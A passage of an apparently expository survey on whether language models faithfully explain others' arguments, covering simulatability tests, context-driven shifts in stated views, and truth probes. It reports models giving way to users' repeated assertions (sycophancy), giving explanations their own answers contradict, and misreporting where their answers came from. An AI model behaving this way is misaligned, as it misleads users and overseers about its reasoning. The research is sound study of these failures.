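In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 42.9% consisted mainly of checking whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, answers that followed such reasoning were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the other answers. Nguyen and Salim then changed the instructions to test whether the checking caused the errors. For "believe" and three similar expressions, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% when they forbade fact-checking and fell to 37.2% when they required it. They conclude that models can keep track of what a speaker believes but often answer whether the belief is true instead.

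The same confusion may explain some of the FaithConflict failures, since telling models to ignore whether a claim is true helped in both studies. It should matter less for contested positions, because checking them doesn't produce a settled answer. KaBLE doesn't test this, because all 1,000 statements in its first-person task are clearly true or clearly false. Neither study asked models about a user's belief in a contested position, such as that voting should be compulsory.

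## Does the explanation carry the source's reasoning?

A model can report an author's conclusion accurately by finding the sentence that states it, which is the first sentence in the voting essay. It can also paraphrase a text sentence by sentence and get every claim right without tracking which claims support which, and the result can pass for a reconstruction of the argument. FaithConflict can't detect this because its documents contain no arguments.

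Someone who has followed an argument can also work out what happens to it if a premise fails and what it implies for a case the author never discussed. To test for this, we have to ask questions the text doesn't answer outright.

### Three tests on the voting essay

Here is a copied summary of the essay on compulsory voting:

> The author argues that voting should be compulsory. She writes that more people vote where the law requires it, and that nobody disputes this. She suspects, but cannot prove, that parties then give more attention to poorer citizens. People already have to sit on juries. She admits that fines hurt poor households more and that she has no full answer to that.

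Unlike this explanation, the attributed reconstruction given earlier identifies turnout as the author's main ground and includes the point that juries and elections both need a cross-section of the public. A marker who checks for five claims (the conclusion, turnout, parties, juries and fines) will give both explanations full marks. A tester could then give each explanation to readers who haven't seen the essay and ask them further questions.

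The premise-change test removes or reverses one of the author's premises. If compulsion didn't raise turnout, very little of her case would be left, because parties would have no new voters to attend to and the election would be no closer to a cross-section of the public. Readers of the reconstruction can work this out, but readers of the copied summary see a list of separate points and will probably think she has lost only one of them. The tester should also reverse a premise that matters less, such as the suspicion about parties. Otherwise a reader who treats every lost premise as fatal to the argument would get full marks.

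For the unseen-case test, suppose a government picks a citizens' assembly by lottery and most of the people it picks decline to serve. The author would probably make them serve, because her reason for jury duty applies directly. But nothing in her essay supports making everyone join a political party, since a party doesn't need a cross-section of the public. A reader who had gathered only that she likes compulsion in politics would expect her to support both.

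The author-confidence test is to sort the claims into those she holds firmly, those she holds tentatively and those she only concedes.

The scores below are invented to illustrate the method.

| Question | Expected answer | Copied summary | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: which of the five claims appear? | All of them | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Premise change: what is left if turnout doesn't rise? | Very little | 0/1 | 1/1 |
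| Premise change: what is left if parties don't respond? | Most of the case | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Unseen case: compulsory service in the assembly? | Her reasons support it | 0/1 | 1/1 |
| Unseen case: compulsory party membership? | Her reasons don't support it | 0/1 | 1/1 |
| Author's confidence in turnout, parties and fines? | Firm, tentative, conceded | 3/3 | 3/3 |

The confidence test doesn't separate the two explanations, because the copied summary kept the author's wording that signals her confidence. The tester can make the test harder by first editing the essay so that its author only suspects that turnout rises but calls the parties' response undisputed. A model that fills in her confidence from other texts will swap the two back. Testers can edit premises in the same way. If the edited essay states that turnout doesn't rise and the model's explanation restores the usual claim, the model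 has reversed part of its source without saying so.

The tester could also put the questions to the model itself. A model might write a thin summary and still answer them all correctly, which would mean it had the reasoning and left it out. Testing the model therefore measures what it took from the source, but finding out whether the summary serves its readers requires testing the readers.

Writing the expected answers is the hard part, because nobody can ask most authors what they would say. An author who wants compulsory voting might still oppose a compulsory assembly because of the cost. Markers should therefore ask only what an author's stated reasons support, and accept "can't tell" where the essay leaves a question open.

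### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

Researchers who study machine decisions have long judged explanations by the predictions they support. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to free-form written explanations on new questions, calling it counterfactual simulatability. They say they were the first to do so. They studied models' explanations of their own answers, not of other people's texts. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to find a BLT in Casablanca, with the explanation that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly wasn't hard to find.

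Chen and colleagues had a language model write related questions for each explanation. A judge then decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied, and the researchers compared this with what the model actually said:

precision = correct predictions / questions where the explanation implied an answer

They used human judges for a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, and precision ranged from 76.8% to 83.9% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People also rated how plausible each explanation was, and these ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012), although the raters agreed with one another moderately well (0.388). If the same is true of explanations of essays, we can't find out which explanation carries the argument by asking readers which one they find more convincing.

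Precision has a weakness, which is that a judge might have guessed the model's answer without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore had predictors make each guess twice, with the explanation and without it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

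The same correction would help with the voting essay. Suppose readers who know only its conclusion get 40% of the changed cases right, readers of the copied summary get 46%, and readers of the reconstruction get 85%. The gains are then 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10 for the summary and 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 for the reconstruction. Without the baseline, the summary would get credit for answers that readers could have guessed from the conclusion.

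Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them descriptions of patients, employees or bank customers. Every model's explanations helped predictor models predict its answers, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictor models to predict the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive straight on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, although the principle implied that it would drive straight on again.

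Later work has moved from prepared datasets to ordinary conversations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in models' replies to real users, edited the prompts and counted how often the behaviour recurred. For example, Gemma-3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Training models to predict the effects of such edits improved their predictions on new cases, but training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models by scoring their explanations on how well a judge can use them to predict the model's behaviour.

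These researchers can all run the model on the changed question and see what it does, which nobody can do with an author. Their use of new cases and a no-explanation baseline does carry over to explanations of texts.

### Reconstruction and memory

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested a task closer to explaining a text. They took arguments from *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and had a language model restate each one as premises and a conclusion. Expert reviewers rejected about a third of these restatements. For the rest, the researchers gave twelve models the passage with either the premises or the conclusion, and asked for the missing part.

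The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of a model's claims that match the reference argument with the share of the reference that the model found. The twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, but much of the shortfall came from the scoring method. A model that lists four possible conclusions, one of them right, gets 1/4 on the first share and 1 on the second, for an F1 of 0.4. A model that correctly splits "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two claims could get 0. When the researchers told models how many premises to give, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.66 on those questions, and others improved by similar amounts.

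Then Kierans and colleagues removed the passage and left only the premises. Scores for recovering the conclusion often rose and otherwise fell only slightly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores rose by between 0.13 and 0.27, and GPT-5.1's rose from 0.54 to 0.68 when the prompt named the moral theory. The researchers conclude that the models reconstruct these arguments from memory.

It is plausible that the models recalled the conclusions from memory, since the arguments are famous, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The models still had the premises, and a good reasoner can work out a conclusion from those without having seen the argument. Changing a premise would help show which they did. One of the example prompts uses the experience machine, an imaginary device that guarantees its user a life of pleasure cut off from reality. The argument is that if only pleasure and pain mattered, it would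 be irrational to refuse the machine. It isn't irrational to refuse it, so pleasure isn't the only thing of value. If a tester changed the second premise to "it is irrational to refuse it" and dropped any other premises that depend on the original, this conclusion would no longer follow. A model working from memory would probably give it anyway, whereas a model that had followed the argument would notice that the premises no longer support it.

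The scores warrant some caution because a single annotator built the reference set, the grading model agreed only moderately with a human grader, and there is no human baseline to show what a good score would be.

Models can still answer from memory when experts grade their answers. *Triangles, Justice, and AI* (2025) reports models' answers to essay questions about political theories, marked as a teacher would mark a student's. A few models did very well, but the paper treats this as only partial evidence that they have an internal map of the ideas. Textbooks and lecture notes contain many sample answers to such questions. Asking a model to explain an essay written after its training ended, with an unusual reason at its centre, would be a better test than asking a standard question about a famous theory.

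### Passing as someone who holds the view

Another way to avoid relying on a marker's reading of the argument is to ask people who hold the position. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed this on Econlib (2011) and called it an "ideological Turing test", after Alan Turing's test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Caplan was replying to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives can't explain liberal ones. He suggested joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians.

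The result depends on who votes. One reader commented under the post that a liberal pretending to be a conservative could probably fool other liberals more easily than conservatives. For fairness, Caplan also wanted to compare people in the same field. Another reader objected that someone can parrot an argument without understanding why its supporters accept it. The hour of questions partly addresses this objection, since a prepared speech won't cover everything the voters ask.

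Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The ideological turing test*, ran a written version of the test with 1,200 people in the UK, 200 on each side of three divisive topics. Participants gave reasons for and against their own position, and people on the opposite side rated those reasons. A participant passed if opponents agreed with the participant's argument for their side at least as much as with arguments from people on that side. Brand and colleagues found high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics. Participants who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational. But the pass mark measures agreement, so a vague reason that nobody on that side could object to might meet it more easily than the reason that actually persuades them.

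To run Caplan's version on a model, a tester could collect short arguments from supporters of compulsory voting, add one by the model, and have other supporters vote on which writer isn't one of them. The model would have to write in its own voice, because "the author argues" would identify it. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, Anthropic trains Claude with a similar standard in mind, which is that people who hold a view would agree with Claude's description of it. That standard is easier to meet than going undetected.

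*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that in 36 ordinary Turing test games played in Finnish, judges' final verdicts on which respondent was the model were right 47% of the time, wrong 44% of the time and undecided otherwise. The paper points out that this alone can't show whether the model imitated people well or the judges were bad at spotting it. A tester could check the judges by including a deliberately weak impostor, perhaps an opponent of compulsory voting who has read nothing about it and poses as a supporter. If real supporters can't pick that person out either, the model's success is weak evidence that it imitated them well.

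Judges may also identify a model for the wrong reason, by recognising its style. Reducing every entry to a plain list of reasons would help, but would also remove some of what makes an argument sound like a believer's.

A language model that passes Caplan's ideological Turing test has a usable representation of how a view's supporters argue, but it may still disagree with them. Caplan designed the test for people who reject the view they are imitating, so passing doesn't require agreement. The premise-change and unseen-case tests also can't show whether a model holds a view. That requires other methods, such as belief-depth tests.

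### When a model has to supply the reasons

A supporter's reasons are often harder to guess than her conclusion. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared essays by people and by models on the same debate questions. The human essays were 1,039 short responses to 195 *New York Times* debates and 448 longer ones from 61 *Boston Review* forums. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote 23,381 essays in three settings:

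- In the default setting, a model received only the question.
- In the diversified setting, the researchers told it to write several essays with arguments as varied as possible.
- In the position-guided setting, it received the main argument, anonymised biography and tone of one human contributor, and wrote an essay from that person's perspective.

Another model extracted each essay's main argument and supporting reasons and judged which overlapped. A main argument counted as unique if no other in the same group and debate made substantially the same point. In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' in the default setting. When told to vary their answers, the models produced many more distinct arguments, but a typical model still covered only about half of the distinct arguments people had made. The five models together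 covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made.

The supporting reasons matter more for explanation. Kim and colleagues examined them in 16 debates where people and models had arrived at the same main argument. In the human essays, 41.0% of the supporting reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% for models in the default setting and 22.9% in the diversified one. These percentages depend on how alike two reasons must be to count as the same. If they must be equivalent, 94.9% of the human reasons and 60.6% of the models' default ones are unique, but the gap between those two groups is about as large.

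Giving the models a person's position helped only a little. When all five models wrote for the same person, 6.8% of their reasons were unique, so they drew similar reasons from the same sketch. When one model wrote for different people, an average of 18.4% of its reasons were unique, less than half the human rate.

The researchers also checked how many of the human writers' reasons appeared in each model's essays on the same debate. A model's essays covered 37% to 44% of them in the default setting and 44% to 47% with the sketches. The count is generous because a reason could match any of the model's essays on that debate, including one written for a different writer.

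The models hadn't seen the essays, and people can reach the same conclusion for many different reasons, so it would be wrong to call this a failure to understand the writers. The human essays in these debates shared a main argument but supported it in widely different ways, so a person given the same sketch might do no better. Kim and colleagues didn't report giving people that task.

The study does show which reasons a model tends to supply when it has to fill a gap. Human writers more often used specific cases, such as the flooding from Hurricane Sandy, while models more often used general frameworks and hedged statements. The models' reasons were also less tied to one side. In 26 debates with strong essays both for and against, model essays on opposite sides shared 12.7% of their supporting reasons, compared with 6.5% for human essays. A model that explains the voting essay from its conclusion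 and general knowledge of the topic might therefore write about civic duty and leave out the need for a cross-section of the public. That explanation would be reasonable, and many supporters would agree with it, but it wouldn't be the author's argument.

Automated graders may not penalise an explanation that replaces the author's reasons with stock ones. Kim and colleagues used six such graders to compare human and model essays with equivalent main arguments. Two reward models, which predict what human raters prefer, favoured the model's essay in every debate. Two general-purpose language-model judges favoured it in about 89% of debates, and a judge of argument quality did so in 96%. Only a grader trained on creative writing had no clear preference. Most of the graders also preferred common arguments to unique ones. If a developer uses graders like these to choose between explanations of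 an essay, a fluent explanation with stock reasons could beat one that keeps the author's own, unless the graders also check the explanation against the text and against changed cases.

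## Does reading or explaining a position change the model's stated view?

After a model explains an essay, both the essay and the explanation are in its context window, the text it can draw on to produce the next token, so both can affect what it writes afterwards. Suppose a user asks a model to explain the voting essay and then asks for its view on compulsory voting. The model might have answered differently if the user had asked before sharing the essay.

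To test for a change, a researcher asks for the model's view, has it read, research, argue or write about a position, and then asks again. Because models pick tokens partly at random, an answer can change even when nothing has happened in between. One control is to repeat the question immediately and count the changes. Another is to have the model read a neutral text of the same length, such as a dishwasher manual, because any long context may change answers. If 8% of answers changed after the model read an essay on the position and 5% changed after it read the manual, the essay's position would account for only about 3 percentage points.

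### Reading and researching political texts

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, used the before-and-after design on 51 political questions. Most are clearly contested, such as whether to support rent control, the death penalty or a universal basic income. The model had to support or oppose each policy, and the researchers counted how many of its choices changed.

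In the reading condition, the model received up to 80,000 words from one of 14 sources, which included *The Conservative Mind* and *Development as Freedom*. Half the sources were conservative and half were progressive. The model had to summarise the parts that captured the spirit of the document, which is close to explaining it. In the research condition, a software agent searched the web for material about the same source and summarised what it found.

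Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour. They gave the model a task with software tools, and another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which political position its choices implied. These are the percentages of stated views and actions that changed:

| Model | Views after reading | Views after research | Actions after reading | Actions after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
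| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

The main results include neither a repeated question nor a neutral text, so we can't subtract chance changes from these figures, but the research column gives a rough upper limit on them. Only 1.7% of GPT-5's views changed after research, so chance probably explains little of the 13.5% that changed after reading. For DeepSeek, the two figures are 12.2% and 10.1%, so chance could explain most of both.

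The direction of the changes is better evidence that the content mattered. Geng and colleagues report that reading moved stated views towards the politics of the source, which random changes wouldn't do. The conservative and progressive books act as controls for each other, since both filled the context with a long political text. Conservative books had the larger effect. The researchers attribute this to the models' mostly progressive starting answers, which left more room to move in the conservative direction.

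The researchers think doing research had less effect because the agent kept only short excerpts and summaries. That is plausible. When they varied the length of two conservative texts, longer versions generally produced larger shifts, but with two progressive texts, a shift usually appeared early or not at all.

The behavioural results are harder to interpret. In one task, the model worked at a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny an applicant whose documents were missing. It denied entry, and the judge recorded support for stricter immigration controls. But someone who wanted more open borders might also turn the applicant away because the job required it. For most of the models, actions changed about as often after research as after reading. For GPT-5 the figures were 9.9% and 10.1%, although its stated views had barely moved after research. Much of this could be random variation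 in how the models carried out the tasks, and we could measure how much only by repeating a task with no reading.

### Debate, persuasion and the direction formula

Geng and colleagues tested debate and persuasion on a different set of questions, made up of 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries. They picked cases on which two models disagreed and had the models discuss each one for up to ten rounds. In the debate condition, both models argued for their own side. In the persuasion condition, one model tried to persuade the other using a set technique, such as citing facts or evoking empathy.

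GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated views after debate and 72.7% after persuasion with facts. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% and 27.2%. However, half the cases were requests that one model had been willing to help with and the other had refused. A model that switched sides on one of these changed its answer about whether to help a user, which is different from adopting a view on rent control. The researchers chose cases that divided the models, so they may also have selected questions on which views were easy to change.

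In the same conditions, the models also gave their agreement as a number from 0 (fully opposed) to 100 (fully in favour). Simply averaging the changes would let movements in opposite directions cancel, so Geng and colleagues corrected for where each model started:

corrected change = s × (score after − score before)

Here, s is +1 if the first score was below 50 and −1 if it was above 50. A positive result means the model moved away from the side it started on.

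Suppose a model scores compulsory voting at 30 before a debate and 55 afterwards. It started below 50, so its corrected change is +1 × (55 − 30) = +25. On a second question, it goes from 80 to 90. It started above 50, so its corrected change is −1 × (90 − 80) = −10, which means it became more certain of its original position. The average corrected change is +7.5. The uncorrected average would be +17.5, which would hide that the second score moved away from the persuader's position.

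The formula can show persuasion where none occurred, which makes the repeated question more important. A model that answered 40 or 60 at random, with equal probability, would have an average corrected change of +10 without reading or discussing anything. If it started at 40, its second score would average 50, a change of +10. If it started at 60, its second score would also average 50, and the formula's minus sign would turn the change of −10 into +10. GPT-5's average corrected change after debate was 29.2 points, and some unknown part of that could have arisen in this way.

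### Writing an essay for one side

People who write an essay against their own opinion often move towards the position they defended, especially if they believe they chose to write it. Psychologists usually attribute this to a drive for consistency. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tested whether GPT-4o would do the same.

In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. It then rated Putin's leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales. The researchers told it that this was an unrelated task and that it should give its "true perceptions" without relying on the essay. They didn't ask for ratings before the essays, so they compared the three groups afterwards, using the statistics group as the neutral control.

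GPT-4o's ratings moved in the direction of the essays, averaging about one standard deviation above the control group after favourable essays and about one below after hostile ones. The researchers note that these effects are large compared with those in human experiments. The comparison is slightly misleading, because these effect sizes divide the difference between groups by the variation within them. Repeated runs of one model are likely to vary less than different people do, which would make the model's effects look larger.

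In a second study of 900 runs, half the prompts ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. The others said it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful because the researchers already had plenty of the other. Ratings after favourable and hostile essays differed by 1.76 standard deviations without the choice and 2.32 with it. Differences in the essays' quality and positivity, as rated by Claude 3.5, didn't explain the result.

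Lehr and colleagues argue that if GPT-4o were just continuing in the tone of the text, offering it a choice shouldn't affect its stated view. They conclude that the model has something that functions like a human sense of self, but they leave open how closely the underlying process resembles the human one.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that everything a model writes depends on its context window, so a "context window effect" can't be an alternative to other explanations. They also repeated the first study, but in some runs the user supplied the essay, so GPT-4o hadn't written anything that its ratings would need to be consistent with. The ratings still followed the essay in the chat interface, through OpenAI's programming interface, and when the whole exchange appeared in one block of text.

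In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny treating GPT-4o as human. They say they claimed only that it mimics human dissonance, and they offer new data that they believe invalidate their critics' evidence.

The criticism is convincing about the first study, since writing the essay wasn't necessary for the effect. It doesn't directly address the second, because Cummins and colleagues didn't vary choice in their new experiments. But the effect of choice needn't involve a self either. In human writing, someone who volunteers to praise a politician is more likely to admire him than someone who has been ordered to. If a model continues the text in the role of such a person, it would rate the politician higher after a free choice. The effect of choice fits the role-play view described earlier at least as well as it fits a drive for consistency.

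### Do stated beliefs predict decisions?

A shift in stated views would matter more if the new view also guided what the model did. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a model's answers about how likely something is can predict its decisions. It used three kinds of problem: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

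They asked the model 16 separate questions about each of 500 cases per domain. In three, they asked it to estimate the probability, in different forms, and in the other thirteen they asked it to make a decision, sometimes about a bet. If a bet wins r points when the event happens and loses one point otherwise, accepting it gains points on average when the probability is above 1 / (r + 1). At odds of 2 to 1, the threshold is one third, so a model that puts the probability at 40% ought to accept.

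Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers, and that it affected each decision like this:

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The researchers estimate α and β from the model's behaviour, with β positive so that a higher z makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α / β. For example, if α = 1.4 and β = 2, this happens at z ≈ 0.33, the right threshold for a bet at 2 to 1.

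For the most capable models, a single number, z, inferred from the probability answers predicted the decisions well, and a z inferred from the decisions also predicted the probability answers. This would not be possible if the answers had no common basis. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best models, one plainly stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent and often required better odds when the same decision was presented as a bet.

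In a further experiment, the researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers given after the same reasoning also generally predicted one another better than answers given after different reasoning.

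A model's stated belief therefore depends partly on the text in its context, and so do the decisions that follow. If this also holds for political views, a model that came to favour compulsory voting more after reading the essay might also advise a town council differently in the same conversation. The experiment also gives a reason to expect chance changes in Geng and colleagues' results. Their debate questions asked the models to give reasons before answering, so a second answer could differ just because the model reasoned differently.

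It isn't clear how far the finding applies to contested positions. Smolin and Wilder used questions with right answers, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and each decision was separate from the others. Whether voting should be compulsory depends on values as well as probabilities, and there is no accepted rule for turning an opinion about it into a decision.

### Asking the model where its answer came from

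It would be simpler to ask the model whether the essay had influenced its view. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) examined what determines how a model answers this kind of question. They gave four open models a one-sentence document and a factual question, such as what the capital of France is. After each model answered, they asked it whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

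A model stores intermediate results for each token it processes and uses them to produce later tokens. In one test, a model read a document saying that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the stored results for the document, or replaced them with those for an irrelevant sentence, before asking where the answer had come from. None of the models changed its account of the source, so they weren't checking their answers against the document available at that point.

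They then took two runs in which a model had answered "Paris", one with a document that said so and one with an irrelevant document. When they copied the stored results for the question and answer from one run into the other, the model's account of where its answer came from changed to match the run they had copied from. This happened in every eligible case, even though the document and the wording of the question and answer stayed the same.

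The model's account therefore depends on something left over from the process of answering. This is more promising than an account made up afterwards from the visible words, but it may still be inaccurate. Afendulev and colleagues included only runs in which the unedited model gave the expected answer and named the expected source, and they don't claim that models are generally reliable about sources.

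The models also can't distinguish whether the stored results record that they used the document or only that the document contained the answer. When a document says that Paris is the capital of France, the models attribute "Paris" to the document, though they give the same answer without it. Similarly, a model that had always favoured compulsory voting might attribute its opinion to the essay. Asking for the model's view before it reads the essay avoids relying on its account of what influenced it.

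### What a shift could mean

A model whose stated view changes after reading the voting essay might have learned from the evidence, might be continuing the essay in the author's voice, or might be trying to please a user who seems to like the essay. It might also have really changed its view, and so defend the new one and act on it for the rest of the conversation. Learning from evidence would normally produce a real change, but merely reading a bad argument might too. This table gives a control for each pair of explanations.

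| Readings | Control | How the results would differ |
|---|---|---|
| Learning or continuing the voice | Give the turnout figures in a neutral table, then give a passionate essay without evidence | Learning follows the figures; continuing the voice follows the essay |
| Learning or pleasing the user | The user states an opinion and supplies no evidence | Only a model that wants to please moves |
| Learning or real change without good reason | Keep the essay's conclusion but replace its reasons with irrelevant ones | Learning largely disappears; the other change remains |
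| Continuing the voice or pleasing the user | The user supplies the essay and says it is wrong | Continuing the voice moves towards the essay; pleasing moves towards the user |
| Continuing the voice or real change | Ask for a decision on a related case, in a different format, and challenge it | A real change carries over and survives the challenge |
| Pleasing the user or real change | A second person with the opposite opinion joins the conversation | A model that wants to please changes sides again |

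Geng and colleagues used a text-similarity model to find the sentences in each source most relevant to a survey question, then blanked them out. In a small test with three conservative texts and ten questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full texts, and the same share when the 200 most relevant sentences were missing. The researchers conclude that the general framing of the text caused the shift more than any information about the topic.

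That would suggest the model is continuing the text's voice rather than learning from it, but the test isn't conclusive, because a book can argue against government regulation without mentioning rent control, and a reader could reasonably apply the argument to rents. Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers when it read only the 50 most relevant sentences, so for these texts the relevant material alone was enough.

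The evidence is clearer that models sometimes give way without learning anything. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that eight models adopted a user's answer in 15.0% of cases when the user just kept repeating it, 12.9% when the user added fallacious arguments, and 13.2% when the user added emotional appeals. Repetition adds no evidence, so pleasing the user is a better explanation than learning. That explanation accounts for less of the reading experiment, where nobody pressed the model to agree, though a model could still take the choice of book as a hint. The hint was stronger in the Putin experiments, where the user had asked for the essay or supplied it.

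Some of these concessions were also short-lived. In conversations where the user's mood changed, GPT-5.6 Luna had dropped 56.5% of its earlier concessions by the fourth turn, and Claude Sonnet 5 had dropped 55.9%. This makes a real change of view unlikely, even within one conversation.

Reading an essay in a chat doesn't change the model's parameters, so the essay won't affect a new conversation unless that conversation includes it or a stored memory of it. Researchers can use truth probes to look for internal changes during the original conversation, but a lasting change to the model requires further training.

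## Measuring endorsement inside the model with truth probes

A model that has just explained the voting essay may say that voting should be compulsory only because it is still writing in the author's voice. The text alone doesn't show whether this is so, so some researchers apply a truth probe to the model's activations to see whether it also represents the claim as true. But a high score could instead reflect something else the model represents about the claim, such as whether the author believes it or whether the character the model is playing would say it.

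### How a truth probe works

Researchers usually train a truth probe on statements whose truth nobody disputes. Sturgeon and colleagues used 800 true statements and 800 false ones. They ran each through the model and recorded the activations at one layer, at the last token of the statement. Each statement then corresponds to a long list of numbers, x. The probe multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

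score = w · x + b

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until true statements mostly get a high probability and false ones a low one. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a statement's activations lie along it.

Chat formatting shifts all the raw scores, so Sturgeon and colleagues converted many of them to a scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1:

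calibrated score = (score − F) / (T − F)

Here F and T are the average raw scores of false and true statements. Suppose F is −2 and T is 3. If "Compulsory voting raises turnout" scores 1 before the model reads the essay, its calibrated score is 3/5 = 0.6. If it scores 2 afterwards, the calibrated score is 0.8, a lift of 0.2.

The choice of layer can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. Sturgeon and colleagues applied a probe trained on plain text to statements in chat format. In Llama 3.3 70B, it ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

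A probe also returns a score for any text, including "Voting should be compulsory", although its training statements included nothing about what ought to be done. The override direction described earlier came from a similar comparison of activations, but it isn't a truth probe.

### Alice's opinion

Nobody can label contested claims as true or false, so a method that needs no labels would be very useful here. Contrast-consistent search, which other researchers proposed in 2022, was meant to be one. It takes a question, adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and trains a probe to give the two copies probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that make this quantity small:

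loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second is small when the probe strongly favors one answer. The hope was that few properties other than truth would behave this way inside a model.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no property of the question fits equally well. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − h]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is 0, so the second term is also 0, and no probe can do better. The property might be that the right answer is yes, or that someone named Alice would say yes.

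The proof shows that such probes are possible, but training might not produce them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, process film reviews. The prompt said that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied, and after each review it added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The unsupervised probes mostly identified whether a review was favourable when the prompt left Alice out, but when it included her, they detected her opinion instead and failed to classify the reviews. In a model further trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

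Farquhar and colleagues explain the probes' results equally well without assuming that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Each text ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so a probe could get her opinion right by detecting whether the same word appeared twice.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem because Alice never states an opinion on the text in question. The model had to sort texts by topic after seeing examples in which Alice answered correctly except about companies, which she misclassified because she disliked capitalism. For new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, while staying accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing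 of Knowledge*, couldn't reproduce the result on three different models, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the one in which Alice states her opinion.

Laurito and colleagues reduced the effect of distractions by grouping similar activations and rescaling each group separately before training the probe. When the prompts ended in irrelevant random words, this raised the average accuracy of contrast-consistent probes from 0.53 to 0.77. They say the method doesn't separate what a model knows from what it simulates someone else knowing.

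Supervised probes, which do use labels, worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. Most later work relies on supervised probes, so it again needs claims with settled answers.

### A character's belief and the story's facts

If a model represents what Alice thinks separately from what is true, researchers could train a probe for each. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tried this with short stories about what people know. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and labelled it twice, once for whether Noor would believe it and once for whether it was true in the story. They call the second label the view of an all-knowing "oracle" and treat it as the model's own belief.

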